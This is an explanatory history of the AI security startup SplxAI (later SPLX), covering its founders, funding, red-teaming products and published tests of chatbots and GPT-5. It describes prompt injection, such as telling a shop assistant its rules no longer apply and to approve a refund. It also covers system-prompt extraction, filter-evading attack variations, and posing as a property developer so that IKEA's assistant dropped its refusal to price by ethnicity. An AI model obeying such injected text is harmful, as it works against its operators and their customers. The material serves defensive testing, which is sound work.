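# SPLX (formerly SplxAI): founding, product, funding and change of name, 2023 to 2025

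## The founders and the start of the company

SplxAI was a Croatian-founded company that tested other companies' AI chatbots for security weaknesses. It later also tested their AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions as well as answer in text. Kristian Kamber, who came from sales, and Ante Gojsalić, who came from AI development, started it in 2023, according to the company. It raised $9 million in two rounds and shortened its name to SPLX in July 2025. That November it became part of Zscaler, an American cloud-security company where Kamber had previously worked.

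### Chatbots and their weaknesses

Before 2023, most companies' chatbots matched a customer's words to scripted answers and failed on anything else. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed that a language model could handle questions nobody had scripted. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such software appealed to businesses with support desks because it answers at any hour and costs little per conversation. By September 2024 chatbots were replacing traditional support teams, according to The Recursive's *Croatia’s SplxAI Raises €1.8M to Enhance AI Chatbot Security*. In a post announcing an investment, *SplxAI raises $2M in Pre-Seed funding round*, Kamber (2024) put the number of people using chatbots at more than 1.5 billion, without giving a source, and singled out healthcare, finance and insurance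 as industries where customers encounter them.

The company that runs such a chatbot, called its operator, guides it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. A bank's system prompt might list the products the model may discuss and the questions it should pass to a human. The customer's message is added as more text, and nothing in the model firmly separates the operator's words from the customer's. Whether it follows the operator or the customer depends on how its developers trained it and how each side words its instructions.

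Prompt injection, meaning any input written to make a language model disregard its operator's instructions, exploits this. For example, a customer might tell a shop's AI assistant that its earlier rules no longer apply and that it should now approve a full refund.

A chatbot can also leak confidential data, because it often has access to customer records or internal documents, and its system prompt may contain information the operator wants to keep private. SplxAI tested a popular workplace productivity tool and found that it could let data leak between colleagues, according to Business Insider's *Security startup SplxAI raised $7 million to preemptively police AI* (2025).

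Off-topic answers are a milder problem. A model trained on much of the internet will respond on nearly any subject, while its operator usually wants it to keep to a few. Fortune (2024), reporting on Lakera, a company that sells protection for AI applications, gave the example of a business that does not want its chatbot to discuss competitors. A bank would want to know if its assistant recommended a rival's mortgage, even though doing so breaks no law and exposes no secret.

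Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. The most worrying case that SplxAI described came from a healthcare company with chatbots in pharmacies. The bots told patients to take pills at the wrong times or gave them wrong directions for using injection needles. Business Insider did not name the healthcare company or the maker of the productivity tool, and the account of both tests comes from SplxAI.

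SplxAI sold tests for prompt injection, hallucinations and biased answers, reasoning that operators are responsible for whatever their chatbots tell people. Only some of these tests concerned security in the older sense of keeping intruders out. A hallucination, unlike prompt injection, can harm a patient without anyone trying to misuse the chatbot.

The same weaknesses can do more damage in an AI agent, because a chatbot that follows an injected instruction produces bad text, while an agent may send an email or change a record. SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025) presented this risk as the main reason investors were interested in the company, since businesses were about to give work to agents built on models that outsiders already knew how to manipulate.

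One defence is a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs while it is in use and blocks some of them. In its March 2025 release, SplxAI argued that developers often train these filters poorly, making them too permissive or too restrictive. SplxAI had an interest in arguing this because it was selling something else at the time, but a filter strict enough to stop every suspicious message will also turn away some ordinary customers.

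SplxAI specialised in red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before others do. Companies have long hired people to do this to ordinary software, typically a few times a year. Gojsalić argued on Google Cloud's security podcast that testing a few times a year does not suit chatbots, and the company summarised his appearance in *GenAI Security* (2024). A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test once proves little. Any update to the model or to an attached database can also introduce a weakness that was absent at the last test. On this view, testing has to run continuously, which people cannot do by hand.

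### Kamber, Gojsalić and their division of labour

Kamber had spent his career selling technology and had never run a company before SplxAI. He began in telecoms and held several sales jobs before joining Zscaler, according to the podcaster Kyle McNulty (2025) in *CEO Kris Kamber on Founder Lessons from Sales and AI Security*. McNulty adds that Kamber described one workplace as full of arrogant and cocky people and explained why that had attracted him. *Meet Kristian Kamber, CEO & Co-Founder at SplxAI*, GoGloby's write-up of a podcast interview, credits him with more than ten years in IT and leadership across Germany, Dubai and the United States, including work in consulting, cybersecurity and regional sales management. Kamber told the interviewer that he had been "a leader in Zscaler" for two and a half years, but he gave no dates, so it is unclear from this when he turned to SplxAI.

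Gojsalić's past is much harder to establish. The notes to SplxAI's podcast *AI Security Revolution* (May 2024) mention his move from AI development to cybersecurity but do not name an employer, and neither do the company's other pages or the funding reports. In its March 2025 release, SplxAI described its founding team as executives with experience at Zscaler and Cisco, the American network-equipment maker. Kamber had worked at Zscaler. The release does not identify who had worked at Cisco, which could be Gojsalić or an early colleague.

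SiliconANGLE went further and reported that many of the founding team were former AI red teamers with experience at Cisco, Zscaler and Wiz, a cloud-security company. But the release mentions Wiz in a separate sentence, about team members who had won capture-the-flag contests (hacking competitions) with Wiz and Black Hat, a security conference. The article probably merged those two sentences, so it is poor evidence that anyone at SplxAI had worked for Wiz. It is even weaker evidence that the founders were professional red teamers, since Kamber describes his whole career as being in sales.

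Kamber was chief executive and Gojsalić was chief technology officer. According to GoGloby, Kamber handled investors, business development and the plan for reaching customers. Gojsalić spoke publicly about the technology. The two earliest entries in SplxAI's dated list of talks are his: a webinar on vulnerabilities in chatbot conversations on 3 April 2024, and the podcast on chatbot threats six weeks later. Kamber's first entry is from June. He also spoke about the technology, in an interview that October on the automated red teaming of agents.

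### From a manual service to a product

The founders traced the company to a chance meeting, after which they noticed that nobody was offering production-ready security for AI systems. This account comes from SplxAI's *AI Security, Startup Struggles, and Redefining Red Teaming* (2025), the notes to a podcast on which both appeared. The notes do not record where or when they met.

According to SplxAI's *Top Security Seller to CEO* (2025), the company began as a service, attacking clients' chatbots by hand and reporting what it found, and the limits of that work pushed it towards automation. A service of this kind grows only as fast as it can hire testers. The work is also slow. Kamber told Business Insider that red teaming an AI system can take weeks or even months, while the client is usually in a hurry to launch. Automating the attacks removes much of that delay and lets the company sell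 the software to many clients at once. SplxAI dated the launch of its platform to August 2024.

According to the same podcast notes, SplxAI hired only AI specialists for this work, avoiding traditional security hires, and built its research and development team in Croatia. The company credited this choice with giving it an edge over competitors. The hiring claim cannot have been true of the whole staff by the time the notes appeared in May 2025, because two months earlier SplxAI had announced Sandy Dunn as its chief information security officer. She had previously held the same post at a customer, Brand Engagement Network.

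Kamber said in the GoGloby interview that the founders "bootstrapped for half a year", without outside investment, and that the first cheque then came from a Swiss entrepreneur. He named neither the person nor the sum. The Recursive listed two angel investors in the pre-seed round of September 2024, David Politis and Elad Schulman, who had founded the software companies BetterCloud and Segasec. The article does not link either man to Switzerland. Kamber is therefore the only source for the first cheque, though he had no obvious reason to invent it.

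Kamber had never raised capital before. He said the founders at first approached investors without much structure and often picked funds that did not suit them. The field was also crowded, with about 100 companies in generative-AI security by his estimate. He compared the process to dating, because other funds became more interested once the Polish firm Inovo had made a written offer. He said that if he could do it again, he would first find advisers who knew cybersecurity and AI.

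### The founding date

The company's March 2025 release gives 2023 as the founding year, as do Arghire's *SplxAI Raises $2 Million to Protect AI Chatbot Apps* in the trade publication SecurityWeek, AIN's *Croatian-founded startup SplxAI raises $7M in a seed round* (2025), and *Three Croatian IT Companies Sold in Just One Week* in the Croatian business magazine Lider. The Recursive gives 2024. Its report on the pre-seed round said that Kamber and Gojsalić had founded the company "earlier this year", meaning 2024, and its *Croatian-founded SplxAI Closes €6.5M Seed Round Led by Bulgarian LAUNCHub Ventures* gives the same year.

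Most of the reports that give 2023 as the founding year accompanied a funding announcement, and their writers may have taken the year from the company, so counting outlets does not settle the question. The two articles in The Recursive are not independent either, since the later one reuses the earlier one's description of the founding and the product almost sentence for sentence.

Given Kamber's half year without investors, the founders must have been at work by about March 2024, because the pre-seed round was public by 10 September 2024 and the Swiss cheque came before it or as part of it. That rules out a start in the middle of 2024, but it fits January 2024 as well as any month of 2023. It also counts against the only exact date available, 1 April 2024, which comes from aifun.cc, a directory of AI products. The entry has no source for the date and appears to list the September 2024 funding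 twice, as two different rounds.

The founders may have begun work in 2023 and incorporated in 2024, which would explain the conflict, but no record with an incorporation date has turned up. The closest evidence is an application to register the name SPLXAI as an American trademark, which TrademarkDir's *SPLXAI Trademark* dates to 23 January 2025. The applicant was SplxAI d.o.o., and "d.o.o." denotes a limited liability company in Croatia and several neighbouring countries. The filing shows that such a company existed by January 2025, but not when it was formed. The company itself gives 2023, which is also the more widely reported date, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

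### Where the company was

Reports place SplxAI in five different cities, three of them in connection with its pre-seed round. The startup platform Vestbee placed it in New York on 10 September 2024, in *Warsaw-based Inovo.vc leads $2M pre-seed investment for New York's SplxAI* (2024). The next day FinSMEs' *SplxAI Raises $2M in Pre-Seed Funding* (2024) put the company in London. CEE Legal Matters put the company in Zagreb in a notice about the law firm that advised SplxAI on the deal.

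The seed round six months later added a fourth city to those given as the company's home. SplxAI issued its release from Dover, Delaware, and Fortune's deals newsletter described the company as "Dover-based", as SPLX's *Press room* shows. Vestbee dropped New York without explanation and called the company Croatian in *Croatian startup SplxAI closes $7M seed round led by LAUNCHub Ventures* (Palchynska, 2025). Lider added a fifth city in November 2025, when it reported the sale to Zscaler and gave the company's home as Split, Croatia.

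Dover is the easiest of these locations to explain. Many American startups register in Delaware for its company law and have no staff there, and SiliconANGLE used the name "SplxAI Inc.", the form of an American corporation. An American parent with a Croatian subsidiary would be a common arrangement for a startup that wanted American investors and customers, and would fit both the "Inc." and the d.o.o. in the trademark application, but no document confirms that SplxAI had this structure. The trademark entry does not settle the choice between Zagreb and Split, because it gives the owner's address as Mandićeva 5 without naming the city. Nothing beyond the articles that named New York and London explains either location.

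Kamber told GoGloby that SplxAI's "product development is centralized in Croatia," while "go-to-market needs to be on-site." He wanted sales and marketing staff near customers because he thought security buyers want to know and trust the people they buy from. The United States was the market he cared about most. SplxAI's *About Us* page, however, listed "Remote-First, always" among the company's values. That is hard to reconcile with an on-site sales force, but it would help explain why reporters disagreed about where the head office was.

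## How SplxAI tested chatbots and agents

SplxAI's first product, Probe, attacked a customer's chatbot automatically, recorded which attacks worked and suggested repairs. The example here uses an invented bank and invented results. The bank's chatbot answers the public's questions about accounts and mortgages, using the bank's product documents. SplxAI's user manual for the platform describes most of the steps such a bank would follow.

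### One test with Probe

Before connecting a client, SplxAI sent it a questionnaire about what the client considered a risk. Business Insider gave two sample questions, one about which topics the chatbot should refuse and one about which parts of the system prompt were confidential. Answers could differ greatly between clients. Kamber said Elin.AI, a chatbot for young people, needed to swear because its users do. The invented bank does not want its chatbot to swear, reveal the bank's rules for approving loans, or recommend rival banks.

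The bank's staff can then connect Probe to the chatbot through an API (an interface that lets one program send messages to another) or a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Slack, or connect it directly to the underlying language model. They choose the API because testing the model alone would miss any filter or database the bank had built around it. They enter the chatbot's purpose and language, and whether it accepts images, voice or documents as well as text. They also record that the chatbot is public and looks up documents before answering. Probe uses those two facts to set a default priority for each kind of weakness, which the bank can change.

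Next the bank chooses its probes, each a set of automated attacks aimed at one weakness. SplxAI's product page, *Probe*, advertised more than 20, and customers could add their own. The platform's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists coverage including prompt injection, social engineering, intentional misuse, bias, profanity, off-topic conversation, hallucination and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). The bank picks the probes for leaked instructions, off-topic answers and promotion of competitors, and adds details of its business so that the attacks suit a bank.

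Probe used a language model to write the attacks, drawing on a database that SplxAI had compiled from hacking contests, open-source data and its own research. Each attack combined three elements. A "strategy" set the order of events, for example whether the attack ran through several conversations and adjusted after each one. A "red teamer" was an instruction to the model on how to turn the stored material into a message for the chatbot being tested. A "variation" then changed the wording or encoding to make the attack more effective or harder for a filter to detect. According to Business Insider, SplxAI could run over 2,000 attacks in less than an hour.

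Each attack ends as "passed" (Probe did not detect the weakness), "failed" (the attack found it) or "error" (the connection broke down). If the bank runs 600 attacks and 90 find a weakness, staff can open any of those 90 conversations and read an explanation of the verdict. Probe calculates a risk score from the number of failures, their severity and their expected probability; a lower score is better. Customers can change the priorities behind the score, so two companies with identical failures may get different scores. The bank can use the score to track its own chatbot from month to month, but not to compare itself with a rival.

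The bank can download the results as a PDF report with suggested repairs. Probe also sorted its findings under published standards, including the EU's AI Act and the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of the main security risks in language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. This was useful because two common older security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, do not cover prompt injection or leaked system prompts, according to Jannawar (2026) in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. Sorting failures under the AI Act's headings does not establish compliance with it, because much of what the Act requires concerns documentation and human oversight, which testers cannot check by talking to a chatbot.

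### The rewritten system prompt

In December 2024, SplxAI added prompt hardening, which rewrites a system prompt so that known attacks succeed less often. Kamber told Business Insider that this feature was the biggest driver of the company's business, because nobody would buy a platform that only ran tests and made suggestions.

The customer selects the weaknesses to address and pastes in its current system prompt, according to SplxAI's *Prompt Hardening*. The tool uses the earlier test results to write a new version and lists its changes. The invented bank's new prompt might include instructions to keep the loan rules confidential, avoid naming other banks and steer customers back to banking. Staff review the new prompt, copy it into the chatbot themselves and run the attacks again.

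SplxAI's *System Prompt Hardening* (2024) describes a benchmark the company ran on two mock travel assistants. The first began with a vague prompt, and 1,319 of 1,987 attacks on it succeeded (66%). After hardening, 353 of 1,610 succeeded (22%). The second began with a clearer description of its job, but about two thirds of attacks on it also succeeded. After hardening, 281 of 1,889 did (15%).

These are large falls, but SplxAI wrote the new prompts in response to its own probes and then used its probes to test them, so the benchmark provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The number of attacks also changed between rounds, and the company did not explain why.

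Both rewritten prompts still contained the secret key that the assistant used to fetch prices, and relied on instructions to keep it from users. Moving the key into ordinary software outside the model would have been safer, because the model could not then leak it.

### Hardening or guardrails

SplxAI argued for hardening prompts because a hardened prompt relies on the model itself, which can take the whole conversation into account. A guardrail works outside the model, sometimes by matching keywords, and can misinterpret what a customer means. *How to Lose Millions with Bad Guardrails*, a post on SplxAI's blog (Lihter, 2024), gave the example of an insurance customer who makes a typing error and asks the chatbot to disregard what came before. The guardrail treats this as prompt injection and blocks an innocent message.

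Lihter estimated that wrongly rejecting 2% of messages could cost a business more than $4 million a year. The estimate assumes that a chatbot receives 20 messages a minute around the clock, each worth $20 in revenue. It also implies that no rejected customer rephrases the question and tries again. At that rate the chatbot would handle about 10.5 million messages a year, worth $210 million, and 2% of that is $4.2 million. Few chatbots can bring in $210 million a year, so the estimated loss is better read as an illustration than as typical.

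Research from outside the company supports the underlying complaint. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) compared existing guardrails and found that stronger security often made a system less usable. Guardrails can also be too weak. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers described a joint study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich got past products from Meta, Palo Alto Networks and Google.

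A hardened prompt can also be too strict. One of the mock travel assistants was instructed to ask anyone who did not write in English to rephrase, an odd rule for a travel company. SplxAI said its checks had found no loss of function, but it published no figures for them. Another chatbot, popular in the Middle East and Africa, was meant to avoid negative remarks about Abu Dhabi's royal family. Kamber presented the result to Business Insider as a success, saying that after hardening "you cannot even ask suggestive questions".

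Hardening also depends on the model obeying its system prompt, which prompt injection undermines. SplxAI recommended combining hardening with other defenses. Its December 2024 post listed six layers of protection, including guardrails, and called hardening the "backbone". By August 2025, after it had begun selling its own guardrails, the company was calling guardrails indispensable.

### What the attacks could show

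Failed attacks reveal much less than a successful one, which shows that a weakness exists. If 2,000 attacks on the bank's chatbot all fail, the usual statistical rule still allows a true success rate for attacks of that kind as high as about 0.15%, or one in 670. Even that limit holds only for attackers who choose their messages as Probe does, and real attackers reuse and share whatever works. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) traces these weaknesses to how flexibly models respond to ordinary language, and no list can include every way of phrasing a request.

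A single attempt can also miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it succeed. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* therefore recommends repeating each prompt and reporting risk as a probability. Probe's customers could do this because it could repeat attacks and numbered each attempt.

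Automated verdicts can also be wrong. Lihter (2024), in *PTaaS (Penetration Testing as a Service) vs Manual Pen-Testing*, conceded that human testers usually raise fewer false alarms and can catch subtle problems that automated tools miss. A bank would benefit from having a person read a sample of the 90 failures and some of the passes.

The company's later tests support Gojsalić's warning about model updates. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 97 out of 100 with a hardened prompt, while the newer GPT-5 scored 55. A bank that switched to GPT-5 without testing again would have badly underestimated its risk. Probe let customers schedule tests daily, weekly or monthly, which is the strongest part of the company's case for automation.

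In its March 2025 release, SplxAI claimed that manual risk evaluations cost five times as much as automated ones. It gave no basis for this, such as prices, hours worked or a description of the two tests compared. SiliconANGLE repeated the claim as "at least five times" and attributed it to the company. On its product page, SplxAI promised deployments 12 times as fast and 99% coverage of the latest attacks, also without a stated basis. Nobody has the complete list of the latest attacks needed to calculate the coverage figure.

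### The attack library

SplxAI presented the size of its attack library as a strength, but its figures are hard to compare. In September 2024 Kamber wrote of "hundreds" of attack scenarios. A month later the analyst firm Intellyx, in *Splx* (2024), credited the company with testing for thousands of possible attacks. An undated banner on SplxAI's website gave more than 1,000 "unique attack scenarios", while the March 2025 release again referred to "hundreds". By November 2025 the company put the number at more than 5,000.

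The library probably did grow, since SplxAI kept adding to it, but some of the variation may come from differences in what was counted. For example, ten strategies, ten red teamers and ten variations would be 30 components that can be combined in 1,000 ways. The company did not define "scenario" in any of these statements, and no outsider has published a count.

### Agentic Radar

Probe tested a system by talking to it, which reveals little about how an AI agent works inside. An agent may pass a request through several models and tools before anything visible happens. In March 2025, SplxAI released Agentic Radar, an open-source tool for mapping these hidden steps. Several chief executives of Fortune 100 companies had asked about red teaming agentic systems, according to Business Insider.

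SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025) describes a tool that uses static code analysis, which means it reads an agent's program without running it. It finds the agent's models and tools and the connections between them, and draws these as a graph. It then lists known kinds of weakness for each of the agent's tools, with suggested fixes, and flags connections that lack a filter or other safeguard.

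Suppose the invented bank builds an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. The graph would show a path from the incoming email to the refund tool, and could reveal that no step on that path checks whether the refund is justified. The bank could fix this before the agent handled any money. It could also aim later test attacks at that path. SplxAI called this a "gray-box approach" because the tester knows part of the system's design.

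Static analysis cannot show whether the model would obey a hostile email, because that depends on how the model handles the text. Finding a filter in the code does not establish that the filter works. The graph may also omit tools that an agent loads only while running and permissions that an administrator has set elsewhere. The developers evidently saw a need for both static and runtime tests, since SourcePulse's *agentic-radar* describes one command for reading the code and another for testing the agent while it runs.

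SplxAI added the tool to its paid platform in April 2025 and extended it in May to suggest improvements to agents' system prompts, as *Harden the System Prompts in AI Workflows with Agentic Radar* (2025) explains. SplxAI's April announcement cited 405 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a sign of success. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, so the figure reflects developers' interest rather than how many companies scanned their agents.

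### The IKEA assistant

SplxAI also tested well-known systems and published the results. In July 2024, *IKEA, ChatGPT, and the Bias Dilemma* (Schultz, 2024) described a test of the shopping assistant that IKEA had launched inside ChatGPT that February. The team got the assistant to reveal its system prompt and to search the internet for whatever they wanted. Schultz considered those problems unlikely in normal use and focused on ethnic bias.

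The team asked the assistant directly for bed prices by ethnic group five times, and it refused each time. The team then posed as a property developer furnishing apartments for four equally large groups, one of which Schultz anonymised as "Y". Over 40 attempts, in which the team rotated the order of the groups, the assistant always gave price ranges. The ranges were about the same for White, Black and Asian residents and slightly higher for group Y.

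The team asked two further questions 20 times each and got contradictory answers. The assistant most often chose White residents as the likeliest buyers of luxury furniture. Asked who was least likely to buy it, the assistant chose group Y most often and White residents second most often. Schultz acknowledged that the samples were small, because ChatGPT limited the number of messages per hour, and asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

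The wording of those two questions is a bigger problem than the sample size. Both questions required the assistant to name one group, so a repeated answer may show only a consistent guess. The team also did not ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, a comparison that would have shown whether IKEA's set-up made any difference. Schultz blamed the model's training data and explicitly said IKEA was not at fault. The post contains no reply from IKEA, and no outside test has confirmed the result. The refusals and the later answers do show that the assistant stopped following its rule against pricing by ethnicity once the request included a business reason.

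### GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and GPT-5

In 2025 the company tested new models soon after their release. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results don't describe the models that companies use now.

The evidence on two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, is thin. Among its press coverage, SPLX listed a TechCrunch article whose headline suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than its predecessors, meaning less likely to behave as its makers intend, but the headline didn't include a measure of the difference. In its post on GPT-5, SPLX named Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, among three other models in which it had exposed a similar weakness to disguised requests, but it gave no success rate or number of attempts for that finding.

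The GPT-5 test is much better documented. SPLX published it on 8 August 2025, a day after the model's release. It ran more than 1,000 attacks on each of three set-ups, which were GPT-5 with no system prompt, with a basic prompt containing general safety instructions, and with a prompt generated by SPLX's hardening tool. It compared the results with GPT-4o's on the same tests. The scores below are rounded to whole numbers, and higher is better. "Business alignment" covers staying on topic, not leaking information and not promoting competitors.

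| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

SPLX concluded that GPT-5 was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". It based this on tests with no system prompt, a set-up few companies would give their customers. SPLX also claimed that hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", although the safety score fell from 57 to 52. SecureWorld also noted this drop in *GPT-5 Under the Microscope*.

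GPT-5's overall score is also puzzling. It fell by 2 points with the hardened prompt, although security rose by 12, business alignment rose by 24, safety fell by only 6, and the score for avoiding hallucinations stayed perfect. If the overall score is a weighted average, safety must account for about two thirds of it or more. SPLX did not publish the weights or explain why GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 with a basic system prompt.

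OpenAI and Microsoft had judged GPT-5 very differently. Microsoft's red team found that it had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). OpenAI reported that over 400 outside testers and experts had done more than 9,000 hours of work. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the model's testing on StrongReject, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, and said the company was continually improving its safeguards. The spokesperson did not address SPLX's individual scores.

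Gojsalić told CyberScoop that the two companies had "probably" used very specific tests with little relevance to industry. He offered no evidence, but different tests could explain much of the disagreement, since a model could do well on one and badly on another. OpenAI's red teaming prioritized dangers such as help with planning violence or making biological weapons, while part of SPLX's score depended on whether a chatbot promoted a competitor.

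NeuralTrust, another security company, also got past GPT-5's safeguards within a week of the model's release, using a series of requests that gradually shifted the conversation. This is independent evidence that people could manipulate GPT-5, but NeuralTrust used a different method and did not check SPLX's scores.

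## Investors, customers and reported growth

SplxAI raised $9 million within seven months, in a pre-seed and a seed round. These are usually a young company's first two sales of shares to raise outside money. Investors and outside reports confirm who took part and the total they paid. The company's growth is harder to judge because SplxAI published percentages without the underlying amounts.

### The two rounds

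Kamber announced the $2 million pre-seed round in a post on 10 September 2024. Inovo led the round, and South Central Ventures and Runtime Ventures joined. The post did not mention the two angel investors (people who invest their own money), David Politis and Elad Schulman. According to FinSMEs, Politis had sold BetterCloud to the private-equity firm Vista, and Schulman had sold Segasec to Mimecast, an email-security company. CEE Legal Matters reported the same sum and three funds.

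On 26 March 2025 SplxAI announced that it had raised $7 million in a seed round from six funds, led by LAUNCHub Ventures. The round was three and a half times as large as the earlier one, and all three funds from that round invested again.

| Fund | What it is | Pre-seed | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inovo | Warsaw fund for young companies in Poland and the wider region | Led | Joined |
| South Central Ventures | Venture fund based in Belgrade | Joined | Joined |
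| Runtime Ventures | Fund for pre-seed and seed investments in cybersecurity | Joined | Joined |
| LAUNCHub Ventures | Bulgarian fund for young companies in Central and South-Eastern Europe, active since 2012 | – | Led |
| Rain Capital | American fund specialising in cybersecurity | – | Joined |
| DNV Ventures | Investment arm of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations, among other things | – | Joined |

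Neither announcement gave the amount each fund contributed. Inovo usually invests between €500,000 and €4 million, according to Vestbee, so it could have supplied most of the pre-seed round of about €1.8 million.

Angel investors also joined the seed round, according to DNV Ventures, which did not name them. StartupIntros, a database of startup deals, lists Mikal Hallstrup and Marius Istrate in its entry *Seed funding round for SplxAI raising $7M in March 2025*. SplxAI's release doesn't mention angels, so the database is the only source for the two names.

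SecurityWeek's *SplxAI Raises $7 Million for AI Security Platform* gave total funding as $9 million, the sum of the two rounds. If the Swiss entrepreneur's first cheque was separate from those rounds, the total is a little higher.

SplxAI and its investors kept the valuation private, and StartupIntros leaves that field blank. The valuation is the price for the whole company implied by the investors' payment, so it can't be calculated without knowing what share they received. For example, a $7 million payment would imply a valuation of $35 million, including the new money, if it bought a fifth of SplxAI, or $28 million if it bought a quarter.

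The only public price for the company comes from its sale seven months later, when Zscaler paid $40.6 million in cash for all of its shares. DNV Ventures' *SPLX joins forces with Zscaler to secure the future of AI* (2025) calls the sale a "successful exit". Funds rarely describe their exits otherwise, so the phrase is weak evidence that the seed investors made a profit. If they did, the seed valuation was probably below $40.6 million, which would mean their $7 million bought more than 17% of the company.

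### Why the investors joined

A demonstration by the founders did much to attract Inovo. Karol Lasota, the Inovo principal who led the investment, wrote on LinkedIn that they had broken into the chatbot of a well-funded American company and extracted sensitive data "within minutes". He called this "a wake-up call" in the post, which Vestbee quoted.

Lasota did not name the American company or describe the data. It is unclear whether the company had agreed to the attack, as red teaming requires. The demonstration was good evidence that the founders could find a serious weakness quickly, but to judge the business, an investor would also need to know whether software could do the same without them and whether customers would pay for it.

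Lasota's other argument, as he told The Recursive, was "In the AI gold rush, sell shovels," meaning that a company selling tools to everyone who builds with AI can do well whichever of them succeeds. Kamber's announcement put the market for generative-AI security at $7 billion in 2024 and $40 billion by 2030, which would be growth of about 34% a year. Kamber gave no source for either market figure.

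Other funds became more interested in SplxAI after Inovo made a written offer. Some of them were probably relying partly on Inovo's judgement, so their interest is weaker evidence about the company than a list of separate investors might suggest. Kamber also wanted investors who knew the field. In security, he told GoGloby, "You sell the team, the tech, and market access." Runtime Ventures and Rain Capital both specialised in cybersecurity and could introduce the founders to possible buyers.

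By the seed round, the company had shifted its pitch from chatbots to agents. SplxAI said in its release that 33% of large companies' applications would include agents by 2028. The Recursive traced this forecast to the research firm Gartner, which put the share in 2024 at less than 1%. The forecast supports the case for agent security in general but doesn't indicate which of the competing suppliers would benefit.

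Business Insider published the 12-slide pitch deck that SplxAI had used to raise money. Its caption to the tenth slide describes a company that tests for weaknesses and edits system prompts to make them safer. The accompanying article gives no revenue figure or valuation, but cites two surveys as evidence of demand. In a 2023 World Economic Forum survey of over 200 business leaders, more than half expected generative AI to favour attackers over the next two years, and just under 9% expected it to favour defenders. In an Accenture survey of 600 cybersecurity executives at banks, four in five thought generative AI was helping hackers faster than banks could respond. Both surveys were about criminals using AI, whereas SplxAI looked for weaknesses in the AI that companies run themselves, so a bank's concern about such attacks does not necessarily mean it would want to buy Probe.

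LAUNCHub's Stan Sirakov made the boldest claim of any investor, calling SplxAI "the only vendor with a plan for managing this risk at scale". That is hard to believe, since Kamber himself counted about 100 companies in the field. Sirakov also cited the team's background in red teaming and its approach to automating it.

SplxAI also suited LAUNCHub's general strategy. According to the notes to the podcast *Future Ventures*, companies from the region, like SplxAI, commonly build their product in Europe and aim to sell it to large American businesses.

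Chenxi Wang, managing general partner of Rain Capital, said that businesses could see the benefits of generative AI while the technology was "still in its infancy", and that they needed rigorous automated testing. Wang's claim that SplxAI was "well-positioned to be a central player" was more cautious than Sirakov's.

DNV Ventures had a commercial reason to invest besides financial return. Its parent also owns the cybersecurity business DNV Cyber, whose chief executive, Liv Hovem, expected the partnership to strengthen its services. Nermina Ek, who led the deal for the fund, praised SPLX's team and said it had quickly brought its product to Fortune 500 companies. The fund invested under a mandate called "Trust in AI".

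The seed round was also oversubscribed, according to DNV Ventures, meaning that investors offered more money than SplxAI wanted to take. Neither DNV nor Kamber said how much more. Kamber said the company had chosen DNV for its technical reputation.

All these investors were promoting a company in which they had just bought shares. An outside analyst, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that SplxAI "could gain a decent share of the IT spending wallet fairly quickly", given the demand for agents. He also commented on the day of the announcement and did not mention having tested the product.

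### Sirakov and Dunn

Sirakov joined the board as part of the seed deal. Lead investors often ask for a seat because the board appoints the chief executive and must usually approve a sale of the company. SplxAI did not name the other directors in its release.

Sandy Dunn joined as chief information security officer (CISO) at the same time. Dunn had held security posts at HP, the health insurer Blue Cross of Idaho, the security company BreachQuest and, most recently, Brand Engagement Network, according to SecurityWeek. A CISO normally protects the employer's own systems, but SplxAI also asked Dunn to develop a product for governance, risk and compliance, the work of setting rules for a company's AI and keeping evidence that it follows them.

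The appointment made commercial sense because SplxAI designed Probe for CISOs at large companies, according to FinSMEs, and Dunn had spent years on the buyer's side of such sales.

Brand Engagement Network was also one of the four customers that SplxAI named in the same release. Dunn had presumably seen the product as a customer, and joining SplxAI suggests a good opinion of it. The move also makes Brand Engagement Network a less independent reference than the other three customers. SplxAI did not say when Brand Engagement Network became a customer or whether Dunn had decided to buy the product.

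### Who the customers were

Brand Engagement Network makes AI assistants for businesses. The other three named customers were KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms; Infobip, a Croatian company that other businesses use to send messages to their customers; and Glean, which sells AI search for the workplace.

Three of these four sell AI products or the channels on which chatbots run. They have more reason than most companies to test their software, because one weakness in it can affect many of their clients. An undated banner on SplxAI's website suggests that Probe had other such customers. It lists makers of customer-service, sales and conversational-AI software among Probe's users, along with banks and insurers.

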